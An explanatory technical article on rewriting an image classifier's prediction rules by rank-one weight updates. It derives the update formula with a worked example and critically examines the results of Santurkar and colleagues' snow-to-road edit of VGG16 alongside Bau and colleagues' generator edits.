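# Rewriting how a trained image classifier treats a concept

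## What it means to rewrite a prediction rule

Rewriting changes how a trained image classifier processes one visual concept, such as snow or a printed word, without retraining the whole classifier. An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "teapot". Its behavior depends on millions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training on labeled photographs. Rewriting alters the weights of a single layer so that the classifier treats one concept as if it were another.

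In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) adapted to classifiers a technique that Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) had developed for image generators in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*. With one altered photograph, Santurkar and colleagues got a classifier to process snowy road as plain road, and its error rate on vehicles in snow fell.

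A prediction rule here is a way the classifier's output depends on a concept in the image. For example, the presence of a road may make the classifier more likely to predict *car*. The classifier learns these rules during training, and they are stored in its weights in a form that people can't simply read.

### From pixels to concepts

Many of the classifiers in these experiments were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 categories. They take a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers, and transform it in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights, applies a simple nonlinear step, such as setting negative results to zero, and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations.

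In a convolutional network, the type that matters most here, activations form a coarse grid that keeps the layout of the picture. Each location on the grid has its own vector, a list of perhaps 512 numbers describing that patch of the image and its surroundings. The last layers combine the whole grid into one score per label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. It is often useful to split such a network at some layer and write it as f(x) = h(g(x)), as *FastCAV* (2025) does, where g is the layers up to the split and h is the rest. The output of h depends on the picture x only through the activations at the split.

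*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) represents a concept like "striped" as a direction in a layer's activations. Kim and colleagues collected pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, recorded the layer's activations for both, and trained a linear classifier to separate them. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary stands for "striped". If a small step along it raises the score for "zebra", the network's zebra prediction depends on stripes. For some concepts, thirty pictures from a search engine were enough. Colors were easy to separate throughout the network, while objects and people became easier to separate in later layers. This method treats a layer's activations as one long vector, whereas rewriting uses the shorter vector at each location, so it can single out a car's wheel and leave the rest of the car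 alone.

### How context becomes evidence

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to make its labels correct, and it can use any regularity in the photographs that helps. Cows mostly stand on pasture in photographs, so grass becomes evidence for "cow". *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the effect in a commercial labeling service. The service labeled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but its five most confident labels for cows on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and not "cow".

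The same paper measured the problem using images from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. A classifier mislabeled 19% of animal images from its training locations and 41% of those from new locations in the same region. Lighting and camera type also vary between locations, so the background may not explain the whole gap. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) better isolated the background's effect by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Standard ImageNet models were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate when the new background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class.

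Newer architectures also rely on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models and found that accuracy was roughly 9 to 19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related ones. When the object was painted out, leaving only the background, six representative models still predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average.

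Such rules are not always mistakes. Grass does make a cow more likely, and a classifier used only on pictures of cows on farms may work better with the rule than without it. Researchers call a concept a spurious feature when it predicts the label in the training data but should not decide it, and whoever deploys the model must judge what should. The rules also differ from class to class. When Santurkar and colleagues restyled the grass in ImageNet photographs, one network's accuracy on "croquet ball" dropped by 25%, while its accuracy on "collie" did not change.

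### The usual remedy and the wooden wheel

People normally change a rule by training the existing model further on new data, for example by gathering photographs of cows on beaches and labeling them. This further training is called fine-tuning.

The first difficulty is getting the photographs. Santurkar and colleagues note that it is hard to get cows to pose. In the wildlife study, the cameras run unattended, but biologists still have to collect the memory cards and experts have to sort the pictures by hand, which Beery and colleagues describe as a severe limit on the research. Artificial images can help. Xiao and colleagues trained a model on objects with randomized backgrounds, and it scored 17.3 points higher than the ordinary model on test images of that kind. But it did worse on the original photographs and needed a whole training set of cut-out objects.

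The other difficulty is that a label gives the right answer for an image but does not specify which part of the image should produce that answer. This would remain true even if photographs were free. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, varying how often the caption was right, and then tested the networks with the captions removed. The networks relied more on the picture than on the caption for cabs, but for cucumbers they relied sometimes on one and sometimes on the other. The labels were compatible with either rule, so they did not determine which one the networks learned.

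Santurkar and colleagues illustrate the point with wooden wheels. Suppose a classifier fails on cars with wooden wheels, and an engineer fine-tunes it on photographs of such cars, all labeled "car". Will it now recognize a scooter with wooden wheels?

Several different changes to the weights would fit the training data. The model could learn to process a wooden wheel like any other wheel, which would also help with scooters and trucks. It could instead learn to treat wood as a sign of "car", which would make it worse at recognising the scooter, because the scooter's wooden wheels would count towards the wrong label. A general increase in the score for "car" would also fit. To rule out the unwanted changes by data alone, the engineer would need photographs of wooden-wheeled scooters, trucks and whatever else has wheels, so the first difficulty would recur for each kind of vehicle or object.

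### Passing on a wooden wheel as a wheel

Rewriting starts from the concept instead of the label. The engineer changes one layer so that its output for a wooden wheel matches what it would have produced for an ordinary wheel.

1. Take a photograph of a car with an ordinary wheel and make a copy in which only the wheel has changed, to wood. The pair of images is an exemplar.
2. Mark the region that contains the wheel. This is the mask. A person can draw it, or a segmentation model (a program that outlines objects) can supply it. Shrink the mask to the size of the grid at the chosen layer.
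3. Run the *altered* photograph through the network and record the vectors that enter the chosen layer at the masked locations. These are the keys.
4. Run the *original* photograph through the network and record the vectors that leave the layer at the same locations. These are the values.
5. Adjust the layer's weights so that the keys now produce the values.

The adjustment is a rank-one update, which adds the product of one column vector and one row vector to the weight matrix and so changes the layer's response along a single input direction. All other layers keep their weights. If the later layers already use wheels as evidence for "scooter", they now receive that evidence from a wooden wheel as well. The calculation does not use the word "car", although the exemplar shows a car. In a variant, the engineer matches keys to values across the whole image instead of only inside the mask, which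 also constrains the layer to keep its old output in the unaltered surroundings.

All this assumes that one key tends to match similar places in many different images. Bau and colleagues observed this tendency in their image generators, and a classifier needs it too if an edit made on a car is to work on a scooter. If the key for a wooden wheel mostly encoded the underside of a car, the edit would affect only cars. If it mostly encoded "round and brown", the edit would also affect barrels and tables.

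In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) review the evidence, most of it from language models, that networks represent concepts as directions. Some concepts don't fit this description, such as the days of the week, which form a circle in some models. They argue that any claim that a network represents a concept as a direction holds only for a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) adds that in image models, a linear classifier may separate two concepts even though no consistent direction leads from one to the other. A method like that of Kim and colleagues can therefore find a concept in a layer without guaranteeing that an edit there will work on every instance, so one has to test the edit and count how often it works.

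Santurkar and colleagues compared rewriting with two forms of fine-tuning on the same exemplars. Local fine-tuning trains only the chosen layer, and global fine-tuning trains that layer and all later ones. Both train on the altered photographs and their label, whereas rewriting does not use the label, and neither confines the change to a single direction. The class that supplies the exemplars, here "car", is the target class. All others, including "scooter" and "truck", are non-target classes.

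### Not deletion, and not the repair of one image

An older way to intervene in a network is to switch off some of its units. A unit is one entry of the activation vector, taken across all locations, and some units respond to recognizable things. In a network trained to name 365 kinds of scene, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) matched units of the last convolutional layer to 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colors, and measured how accuracy on "ski resort" changed as more units were removed. According to *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing one unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a single class.

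Deletion removes evidence without replacing it. If an engineer silenced the units for snow, the classifier would still lack the road that normally helps it recognize a bus on a snowy road. Rewriting makes the classifier treat the snow as road, which supplies the missing evidence. As with deletion, however, the classifier can no longer use snow as evidence, and Santurkar and colleagues warn against such an edit when some classes cannot be recognized without it. Some rewrites also closely resemble deletions. Mapping the printed word "iPod" to blank paper is technically a rewrite, but its effect is close to deleting the word.

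The edit is also meant to work on more than one photograph. An engineer could correct a single prediction by retouching the photograph, but the classifier would still fail on the next one. Changing the weights does not guarantee that the correction will generalize, either. Bau and colleagues point out that when every weight in an image generator can change, the optimization quickly fits the appearance of the few examples and fails to generalize, so they confined the change to one layer and one direction.

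### Counting what an edit fixes and what it breaks

Three measurements recur in the experiments. Two of them count repaired errors, using test photographs in which the concept has been altered, such as vehicles given wooden wheels. Santurkar and colleagues keep only the photographs that the classifier labeled correctly before the alteration, since an edit to the wheel cannot be expected to cure a mistake with some other cause. The score is then:

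errors corrected = (mistakes before the edit − mistakes after the edit) / mistakes before the edit

If a classifier makes 40 mistakes on the altered photographs before the edit and 30 after it, the edit has corrected 25% of the errors, so its score is 25%. If the mistakes rise to 50, the score is −25%. Santurkar and colleagues compute the score separately for the target class (other cars with wooden wheels) and for non-target classes (scooters and trucks with wooden wheels). A classifier that had merely learned to associate wood with cars would score well on the cars and badly on the scooters and trucks.

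The third measurement is damage to everything else, taken as the drop in accuracy on the unaltered test set. In their large comparison, they accepted only settings that lowered accuracy by at most 0.25%. This limit is strict as an average, but the ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, about fifty per class, so it allows about 125 additional errors. An edit could cause the classifier to get every image in two classes wrong and still pass, so the overall figure has to be read together with the accuracy on the classes that depend on the rewritten concept.

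## Turning domes into trees: the weight update and why it spreads

Bau and colleagues rewrote image generators, which are networks that turn a list of random numbers into a picture. One generator had learned to draw churches from 126,000 photographs. They changed one of its 14 convolutional layers so that the generator would draw trees where it used to draw domes, a combination unlike anything in the photographs.

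To request such a change, a user copies a tree from one generated picture with the mouse, pastes it over a dome in another, and marks domes in a few more pictures to show where the change should apply. The program turns these gestures into keys and values at the chosen layer and computes new weights, which takes about eight seconds on one graphics card. The generator then draws every picture with the altered layer.

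To measure the result, Bau and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures and ran a segmentation model on them. It classified 48.65% of the former dome pixels as tree. Santurkar and colleagues describe the aim as replacing all domes, so the result falls well short. A second edit, from domes to pointed spires, changed 92.03% of the dome pixels.

Bau and colleagues also measured how much each picture changed outside the dome regions. They used LPIPS, which uses another neural network to approximate how different two images look to people. A value of 0 means no difference.

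| Method | Domes to trees: dome pixels changed | Domes to trees: change elsewhere | Domes to spires: dome pixels changed | Domes to spires: change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 48.65% | 0.03 | 92.03% | 0.02 |
| Training one layer without restriction | 41.32% | 0.45 | 80.69% | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 10.16% | 0.31 | 41.16% | 0.36 |
| Copying pixels between matched pictures | 46.44% | 0.09 | 69.99% | 0.08 |

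Training one layer freely changed nearly as many dome pixels as rewriting, but it changed the rest of the picture far more. Fine-tuning all the weights did worse on the domes too. People who compared pairs of spire pictures preferred the fully fine-tuned generator's version to the rewritten generator's in only 27.1% of 1,000 judgments. They preferred the original generator's pictures to the rewritten ones in 63.8% of judgments, so the edit made the pictures somewhat less realistic.

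Rewriting was weaker on faces. When Bau and colleagues edited a face generator to produce more open-mouthed smiles, rewriting raised the share of smiling faces from 78.37% to 84.37%. Unrestricted training of one layer raised it to 90.94%, but it also changed more outside the mouth (0.30, compared with 0.04 for rewriting).

Another test removed the stock-photo watermarks that the church generator had learned to draw. Of 1,000 pictures from the original generator, 64 had visible text in the middle and 26 had it at the bottom. Switching off the 30 units most closely tied to the text cleared the middle but left six watermarks at the bottom. Switching off 60 units left four and began to alter the main content of the pictures. A rank-one update left none, even though Bau and colleagues had used a single picture cleaned by the 30-unit deletion as its target.

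They also reversed a relation between objects far apart in an image. A generator of kitchen scenes drew bright reflections on tables when the wall had bright windows. After a rank-one update based on 15 pairs of scenes, adding windows made the reflections dimmer. They show this in sample pictures but don't report how often it works.

### A layer as a memory

Bau and colleagues account for the reach of these edits by treating the layer as a linear associative memory, a matrix that stores pairs of vectors. Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each described such a memory in 1972, and Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, point to related work from the 1960s. Multiplying the matrix W by a key k retrieves the value v that belongs to it:

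v ≈ Wk

The simplest case has keys of length 1 that are all perpendicular to one another. Storing a pair means adding the product of its value and its key, v kᵀ, to the matrix. (The raised T turns a column vector into a row.) When this matrix multiplies the first key, the first pair contributes v₁ times k₁ᵀk₁, which is v₁. Every other pair contributes zero, because its key is perpendicular to k₁. Retrieval is therefore exact, but the number of pairs can't exceed the number of entries in a key, so a memory whose keys have 512 entries holds at most 512 pairs.

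Storing more pairs means accepting some error. The usual choice is least squares, which picks the W that minimizes the sum of ‖v − Wk‖² over all pairs. Each stored pair then influences what the matrix returns for the others.

The church generator's weights came from training on pictures, not from a list of key-value pairs that someone put into it. The memory is a way of describing those weights. Under this description, turning domes into trees means replacing one entry so that the key for "dome" retrieves the value for "tree".

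### Deriving the update

Let k∗ be the key to change and v∗ its new value. The new matrix W′ must satisfy W′k∗ = v∗. Many matrices do, and the best one changes the layer's outputs for existing keys as little as possible.

The calculation summarizes those keys in a matrix C, the sum of k kᵀ over all of them. Each entry of C sums the product of two features across the keys, so it measures how strongly the two occur together. The update then takes five steps.

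1. Write D for the change in the weights, W′ − W. The requirement becomes Dk∗ = r, where r = v∗ − Wk∗ is the gap between the new value and the current output.
2. The output for an existing key k moves by Dk, so the total disturbance is the sum of ‖Dk‖² over the existing keys. Each row of D contributes separately. If a is one row, written as a column vector, its contribution is the sum of (aᵀk)², which equals aᵀCa.
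3. Minimize aᵀCa for each row, subject to aᵀk∗ being equal to the matching entry of r. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the condition for a minimum is 2Ca = λk∗, so a is a multiple of C⁻¹k∗.
4. Choose the multiple that meets the requirement. This gives a = (entry of r) × C⁻¹k∗ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).
5. Stack the rows to get the whole matrix:

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

Every row of the change is a multiple of C⁻¹k∗, so the update is rank-one. In the linear case, this form follows from minimizing the disturbance and does not have to be imposed. The direction C⁻¹k∗ depends on the key and on C but not on the new value, so turning domes into trees would use the same direction as turning the same domes into spires. The derivation requires C to be invertible, which means that the existing keys must span the whole key space.

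Bau and colleagues instead minimize the error on the stored values and assume that the original W was already the least-squares solution for them. Comparing new outputs with old ones leads to the same update without that assumption, which is hard to check for a network trained on images. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) write out the formula with its denominator and apply it to language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

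In practice no one has the full list of existing keys either. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) treat the stored keys as a random sample of the layer's inputs and estimate C from such a sample. For their classifiers, Santurkar and colleagues compute C from the keys of the entire test set. Multiplying C by a constant changes the numerator and denominator of the formula above equally, so an average over a sample works as well as a sum.

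### One ratio for reach and side effects

Multiplying the new matrix by any key k shows what the edit does to it:

W′k = Wk + ρ(k) × (v∗ − Wk∗), where ρ(k) = (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The output for every key moves in the same direction, from the old value of k∗ towards the new one. The ratio ρ(k) determines how far it moves. The ratio is 1 for k∗ itself. A key with ratio 0 keeps its old output, and one with ratio 0.5 gets half the change. The ratio can also be greater than 1, or negative, which moves the output the opposite way.

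Suppose the edit turns domes into trees. If k comes from a dome in another picture, a ratio near 1 means the edit generalizes as the user hoped. But if k comes from a round window, the same ratio means that the window's output moves just as far from "dome" towards "tree", which is a side effect. The formula is the same in both cases, so an edit can change other domes without changing round windows only if the layer's keys already separate the two.

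Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived the same ratio for language models in *Knowledge in Superposition* and interpreted it geometrically. Whitening the keys transforms them so that their features are uncorrelated and have equal spread. The ratio is the dot product of the two whitened keys divided by the squared length of the whitened k∗, so it is zero exactly when the whitened keys are perpendicular.

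A layer can't keep every pair of keys perpendicular if it has to represent more things than a key has entries. Hu and colleagues found that most of the ratios in the language models they measured were close to zero, but a minority were much larger. An edit to a layer with this pattern would barely disturb most unrelated keys but badly disturb a few.

The choice of k∗ therefore matters as much as the choice of v∗. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) derives an upper bound on k∗ᵀC⁻¹k for unrelated keys and notes that the position of the new key affects both its intended target and its neighbors.

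### A worked example with two features

Suppose keys and values have only two entries, and the layer returns each key unchanged, so W is the identity matrix. The existing keys are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Summing k kᵀ over these keys gives C = [[2,1],[1,2]], where each inner bracket is a row. The edit should make the layer return v∗ = (0,1) for the key k∗ = (1,0).

The gap r is (0,1) − (1,0) = (−1,1). The inverse of C is [[2,−1],[−1,2]] divided by 3, so C⁻¹k∗ = (2/3, −1/3). The denominator k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ is 2/3, and dividing by it gives the row (1, −0.5). The update is the product of the column (−1,1) and this row:

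W′ = [[1,0],[0,1]] + [[−1,0.5],[1,−0.5]] = [[0,0.5],[1,0.5]]

The ratio for any key is its first entry minus half its second. The table compares this update with one that leaves out C, which is the same as replacing C with the identity matrix. Without C, the ratio is the key's first entry, and W′ = [[0,0],[1,1]].

| Key | Old output | Ratio with C | New output with C | Ratio without C | New output without C |
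|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), the edited key | (1,0) | 1 | (0,1) | 1 | (0,1) |
| (1,2) | (1,2) | 0 | (1,2) | 1 | (0,3) |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | 0.5 | (0.5,1.5) | 1 | (0,2) |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | −0.5 | (0.5,0.5) | 0 | (0,1) |

With C, the update leaves the output for the key (1,2) unchanged and moves the output for (1,1) by half the full change. Both outputs would move by the full change without C, because both keys have the same first entry as k∗.

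The last row shows that C doesn't protect every key. The key (0,1) wouldn't move without C, but with C it moves by half the full change in the opposite direction. The update minimizes the total squared movement of the existing keys, so it can move one key more to move another less. For the three existing keys here, that total is 3 with C and 4 without it. The edited key has to move and contributes 2 to both totals, so C halves the avoidable part from 2 to 1.

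### What C adds, and what it costs

The two features in the example tend to occur together, which is why C has positive numbers off its diagonal. The first feature is therefore weak evidence that a key resembles k∗, since keys with both features have it too. The key k∗ has the first feature without the second, so the row (1, −0.5) counts the second feature against a match.

Similarly, if domes in a picture share features such as "stone" or "pale against the sky" with many other parts of a church, an update along the raw key would alter all of those parts too. Multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which the layer's keys vary a lot and increases the weight of rarer ones.

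Without C, the update becomes the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. Irie and Gershman describe this rule as looking up the value currently attached to a key, removing it and adding the new one. It uses the same gap, v∗ − Wk∗, but changes the weights along k∗ itself. With a suitable step size, it also stores the new pair exactly, so the only benefit of C is in how the update affects other keys.

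That benefit can come with weaker generalization. Suppose another instance of the concept has the key (1,0.2) instead of (1,0). Without C it gets the full change, while with C it gets 90% of it. A larger difference in the same direction would reduce the change further, and an input with the key (1,2) would get none. This is desirable if that input shows something else, but not if it shows an unusual example of the concept.

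Two papers on language models address the two sides of this trade-off. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) tested 1,000 factual edits with and without whitening the layer's inputs, which is what C does here, and found that the models deteriorated badly without it. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) argues that C can also amplify errors when the same fact reaches the layer through a slightly different key. Both results are consistent with the arithmetic above, though neither transfers directly to images.

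### From a matrix to a convolutional layer

Bau and colleagues rearrange a convolutional layer's weights into a single matrix without changing what the layer computes. For example, a layer might receive 512 numbers at each location and produce 256, using a kernel that covers 3 by 3 locations. Each key holds the 512 numbers at one location, and its value is what that location contributes to the 3 by 3 block of outputs around it, which is 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304 numbers. The matrix therefore has 2,304 rows and 512 columns.

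The harder problem is that a layer, as Bau and colleagues define it, also includes nonlinear steps after the multiplication, such as setting negative numbers to zero. The formula for the gap no longer applies, because v∗ now describes the output after those steps. They keep the part of the solution that still makes sense, which is the direction d = C⁻¹k∗, and search for the rest:

find the Λ that minimizes ‖v∗ − f(k∗; W + Λdᵀ)‖

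Here f is the whole layer, including its nonlinear steps, and Λ is a column vector with one number per row of the matrix. In this example, the search adjusts 2,304 numbers, while unrestricted training of the layer would adjust about 1.18 million. Santurkar and colleagues use the same form for classifiers and found that removing the rank restriction made their edits less effective.

A real edit involves more than one key, since a dome covers many locations and the user may mark several domes. These keys must be combined into one direction. Bau and colleagues whiten them, find the direction that captures as much of them as possible, and convert it back to the original features. Santurkar and colleagues instead describe taking the top eigenvector of the keys (the direction that best summarizes them) and multiplying it by C⁻¹. With only one key, both methods give C⁻¹k∗, up to scale.

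Marking several pictures worked better than marking one. When Bau and colleagues computed the direction from a single picture, the edit changed 39.72% of dome pixels to tree, compared with 48.65% when they used several. The difference was smaller for spires, 90.14% compared with 92.03%. One dome's key presumably includes details of that particular dome, and combining several keys gives more weight to what the domes share.

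The method of searching for Λ also matters. One can adjust Λ directly, or adjust all the layer's weights and regularly project the result back onto the permitted direction. Bau and colleagues used the second method, projecting every ten steps, for the results in their main comparison. Adjusting Λ directly changed more dome pixels to tree (59.43%), but it raised the change elsewhere from 0.03 to 0.13. For spires, it did worse on both measures, changing 80.03% of dome pixels with a change of 0.10 elsewhere. Both methods produce an update of the same restricted form, so fixing the direction doesn't determine how well an edit works.

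### Where the linear picture stops being exact

When the layer multiplies any key k by its weights, the key's contribution shifts by exactly dᵀk / dᵀk∗ times the shift for k∗, whatever Λ the search has found. The nonlinear steps then change the proportions. Suppose an edit adds 1 to the same output at two locations. If the output was 2 at the first location, it becomes 3. If it was −4 at the second, it becomes −3, but the layer sets both values to zero, so the edit has no effect there.

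The ratio predicts movement inside the edited layer, but later layers add more nonlinear steps. Half the full change might or might not flip the label, depending on how close the classifier's scores were, so the number of changed labels has to be measured experimentally.

A 3 by 3 kernel causes a different complication, because each output location adds up contributions from nine neighboring keys. An edit to the dome's key also reaches locations just outside the dome, while an output at its edge gets only part of the change. The memory view works best when neighboring locations are fairly independent. To find layers where this holds, Bau and colleagues rendered small patches of activations in isolation and compared them with patches of the same size cropped from complete images. The closer the match, the less the patches depended on their surroundings. The memory view fit best in layers 6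 to 11 of the type of generator they used for churches and faces, and from layer 4 onwards in the kitchen generator. A classifier doesn't produce an image, so this check can't be applied to it directly.

One direction may not cover a concept. Bau and colleagues used a rank-one update to turn domes into trees but a rank-ten update to turn them into spires. They needed three directions to remove glasses from faces, and even then the lens distortion and some of the side pieces remained. With several directions, a single ratio no longer describes the edit, because each direction matches a key to a different degree and changes the output differently. Adding directions lets an edit cover more varieties of a concept but also gives unrelated keys more ways to match.

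## Treating snow as road in an ImageNet classifier

An edited classifier is easier to judge than an edited image generator, because one can count its correct labels before and after the edit. Bau and colleagues needed a second network to find the domes and trees in their generator's pictures. Santurkar and colleagues counted correct labels for images of vehicles on snowy roads before and after editing VGG16. This network has 13 convolutional layers followed by three layers that turn the whole grid of activations into scores. They had trained it on ImageNet, where it labeled 73.70% of the test images correctly.

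They print four photographs that the edit corrected:

| Photograph | Label before the edit | Label after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car | Amphibian (an amphibious vehicle) | Racing car |
| Motor scooter | Snowmobile | Motor scooter |
| Car wheel | Snowplow | Car wheel |
| Traffic light | Snowplow | Traffic light |

Three of the four wrong labels are names of machines made for snow. Most snowplows in ImageNet presumably appear with snow and few traffic lights do, so training would make snow count towards "snowplow" and against "traffic light". Mapping snow to road can therefore help both by removing evidence for "snowplow" and by supplying the road that usually accompanies a traffic light. The corrected labels alone don't show how much each effect contributed.

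### One police van, with and without snow

For the exemplar, Santurkar and colleagues took an ImageNet photograph of a police van, marked the road by hand and replaced it with a snow texture from Flickr. The edit used no photographs of real snowy roads.

As in the wooden-wheel example, the keys come from the altered picture and describe snow under a van, while the values come from the original and describe road under a van. Taking both from the altered picture would only reproduce what the layer already does, and swapping the two pictures would make the layer treat road as snow.

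Santurkar and colleagues edited the last convolutional layer, which holds about 2.4 million of VGG16's 138 million weights. At this depth the grid has 14 by 14 locations, and each key is a list of 512 numbers. If the road fills the lower third of the picture, it covers about 65 locations. The method combines the keys into one direction and searches for the best change along it, as it did for the domes. The search took 20,000 steps with a step size of 0.0001 and did not use the label "police van". They report that such an edit takes a little over a minute on one graphics card.

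Santurkar and colleagues used no mask here, so the goal of the search also included keeping the old outputs outside the road. In VGG16, a key at this layer can depend on an area up to 164 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide. Putting snow under the van therefore changes the keys on the van too, and the goal includes restoring their outputs to what they were when the van was on the road.

They took the number of steps, the step size and the choice of layer from their large test on artificially altered images, because there were too few snow photographs to set some aside for tuning. They add that tuning directly on the snow photographs would have given quite similar results.

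### Skip connections in residual networks

VGG16 passes activations straight from one layer to the next. Residual networks, such as ResNet-50, also have skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. If someone edits a layer inside the block, the skip connection still carries the unedited representation of snow past it, which can weaken or cancel the edit.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, the first for snow and the second for road. In the original picture, the skip connection carries (0,2) and the block's last layer adds (0,1), so the total is (0,3). In the altered picture, the skip connection carries (2,0). An edit that matched only the last layer's output would make that layer add (0,1) again, and the total would be (2,1), which is still more snow than road.

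Santurkar and colleagues therefore edit only the last layer of a block, just before the addition, and treat the total as that layer's output. The target is then (0,3), so the layer has to add (−2,3), which cancels the snow and supplies the road. It can add a negative number because a standard residual block applies its final nonlinear step after the addition. A change to an earlier layer would have to pass through the rest of the block first, and matching activations there would ignore the skip connection. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues follow the same rule when they edit residual networks in *Edit at your own risk* (2023).

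### Seven kinds of vehicle and roadside object

For the test, Santurkar and colleagues chose seven ImageNet classes whose pictures often contain roads: racing car, army tank, fire truck, car wheel, traffic light, school bus and motor scooter. They searched Flickr for each class name followed by "on snow" and kept the photographs that clearly showed both the object and a snowy road. This gave them about 20 photographs per class, but only nine of traffic lights. Police vans are not among the seven classes, so any improvement has to carry over from one kind of object to another.

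After the edit, accuracy improved consistently across multiple classes. Santurkar and colleagues plot each class's accuracy before and after as bars without printing the values, so the size of the improvement can't be stated precisely.

Even exact values would be rough estimates, because each class has so few photographs. One more correct label raises accuracy by 5 percentage points in a class of 20 photographs and by 11 in a class of nine. Suppose the edit changes the correctness of five labels in a class of 20. If corrections and new mistakes were equally likely, all five changes would go the same way about 6% of the time, so a gain of 25 points in a single class could be luck. The whole set of roughly 130 photographs gives better evidence, as does the improvement across several classes.

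However, all the bars come from one edit, based on one police van and one snow texture. This edit worked on several classes, but the bars don't show how often an edit based on another van or texture would work as well. Marking several pictures helped Bau and colleagues when they edited domes, so the choice of exemplar probably matters here too.

The choice of photographs also limits the result. All of them clearly show the object on a snowy road, which is the situation the edit was designed for. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the task could be relevant to self-driving cars, but a car's camera would also record distant, half-hidden and badly lit vehicles. Brown and colleagues note that ImageNet's own pictures also came from Flickr, so apart from the snow, the test photographs probably resemble the training data.

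The test has no snow-free copy of each photograph for comparison. When the classifier mislabels a scooter on snow, the cause may therefore be the snow or an unusual angle or model of scooter. The test measures accuracy on snowy photographs, not the share of snow-related mistakes that the edit repaired.

### Was the comparison with fine-tuning fair?

Santurkar and colleagues report in their blog post *Editing a Classifier* that neither local nor global fine-tuning on the same altered van corrected any of the classifier's wrong predictions on the snow photographs.

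Rewriting had more information, though, because it used the van on the road as an example of what the layer should produce for the van on snow. Fine-tuning had only the van on snow and the label "police van", which is wrong for every photograph in the test. If the classifier already labeled the altered van correctly and with high confidence, fine-tuning would also have had very little to correct, while rewriting would still have had a difference between snow and road to remove.

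The settings are a less likely explanation. Fine-tuning ran for 400 steps, far fewer than rewriting, but in their large test Santurkar and colleagues tried several step sizes and found that more steps would not have helped.

Brown and colleagues also trained one layer of VGG16 using both pictures, so that it would produce the same output for the picture with snow as for the original with road. In one version, all of the layer's weights could change. In another, the change had to be rank-one but could be in any direction, and the training did not use C. They then mixed the original and edited weights in different proportions and tested each mixture on the Flickr snow photographs and on ImageNet.

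In both versions, accuracy on the snow photographs rose as the share of edited weights increased, while accuracy on ImageNet generally fell. Training one layer can therefore help with snow if it matches the activations of two pictures. Some of rewriting's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning probably comes from this matching rather than from how the update is derived.

The mixtures also let a user apply only part of the edit, such as half, if the full edit damages other classes too much. The improvement on snow is then smaller.

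### The 246 test images that contain snow

Making a classifier treat snow as road might also make it worse at recognizing things that belong in snow. To check this, Santurkar and colleagues ran a segmentation model on ImageNet's 50,000 test images and found 246 that contain snow. The edit reduced the classifier's accuracy on these images from 92.27% to 91.05%, or from 227 correct labels to 224.

They describe this as three images that the edit made incorrect, and conclude that the edit does not disproportionately affect the classifier. But three is a net difference, so the edit could have made three images incorrect and corrected none, or made 13 incorrect and corrected ten. The classifier got 19 of these images wrong before the edit, so the edit corrected at most 19 and made between 3 and 22 incorrect.

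The totals also don't show which classes lost accuracy. Three losses spread across three classes would hardly matter, but if the 246 images included ten snowplows and all three losses were among them, accuracy on those snowplows would have fallen by 30 percentage points.

It is not obvious which classes the 246 images come from. The ImageNet classes for skis, snowmobiles, snowplows, dogsleds and alps have 50 test images each, or 250 in total. If most of those show snow, either they make up a large part of the 246 or the segmentation model missed many of them. The classifier was far more accurate on the 246 images than on the whole test set, perhaps because snow helped it recognize many of them.

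The edit may have done so little damage because the classifier can recognize skis by their shape, without the snow. In that case, the layer now treats the slope as road, and the damage could appear in pictures where the skis are hard to see. Alternatively, snow on a ski slope may have a different key from snow under a van, so the edit barely reaches it and the slope is still processed as snow.

The ratio ρ(k) derived for the weight update could help distinguish the two explanations. A user could calculate it for the snowy locations in the 246 images, taking the snow under the van as k∗. Values near 1 would support the first explanation, and values near 0 would support the second.

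The check is not entirely independent of the edit. Santurkar and colleagues computed C from the keys of the whole test set, so they designed the update to disturb these images, along with the rest, as little as possible. These images are only 0.5% of the test set, so the overlap probably made little difference.

### When a class needs the snow

An edit like this is unsuitable where snow is essential for recognizing a class. In VGG16, everything the later layers receive has passed through the edited layer, so if that layer gives the same output for snow as for road, the later layers can't distinguish the two. The classifier may still recognize a snowplow by its blade. But snow is the only difference between a road blocked by snow and a clear one, so the edit would make it impossible for a classifier to distinguish them.

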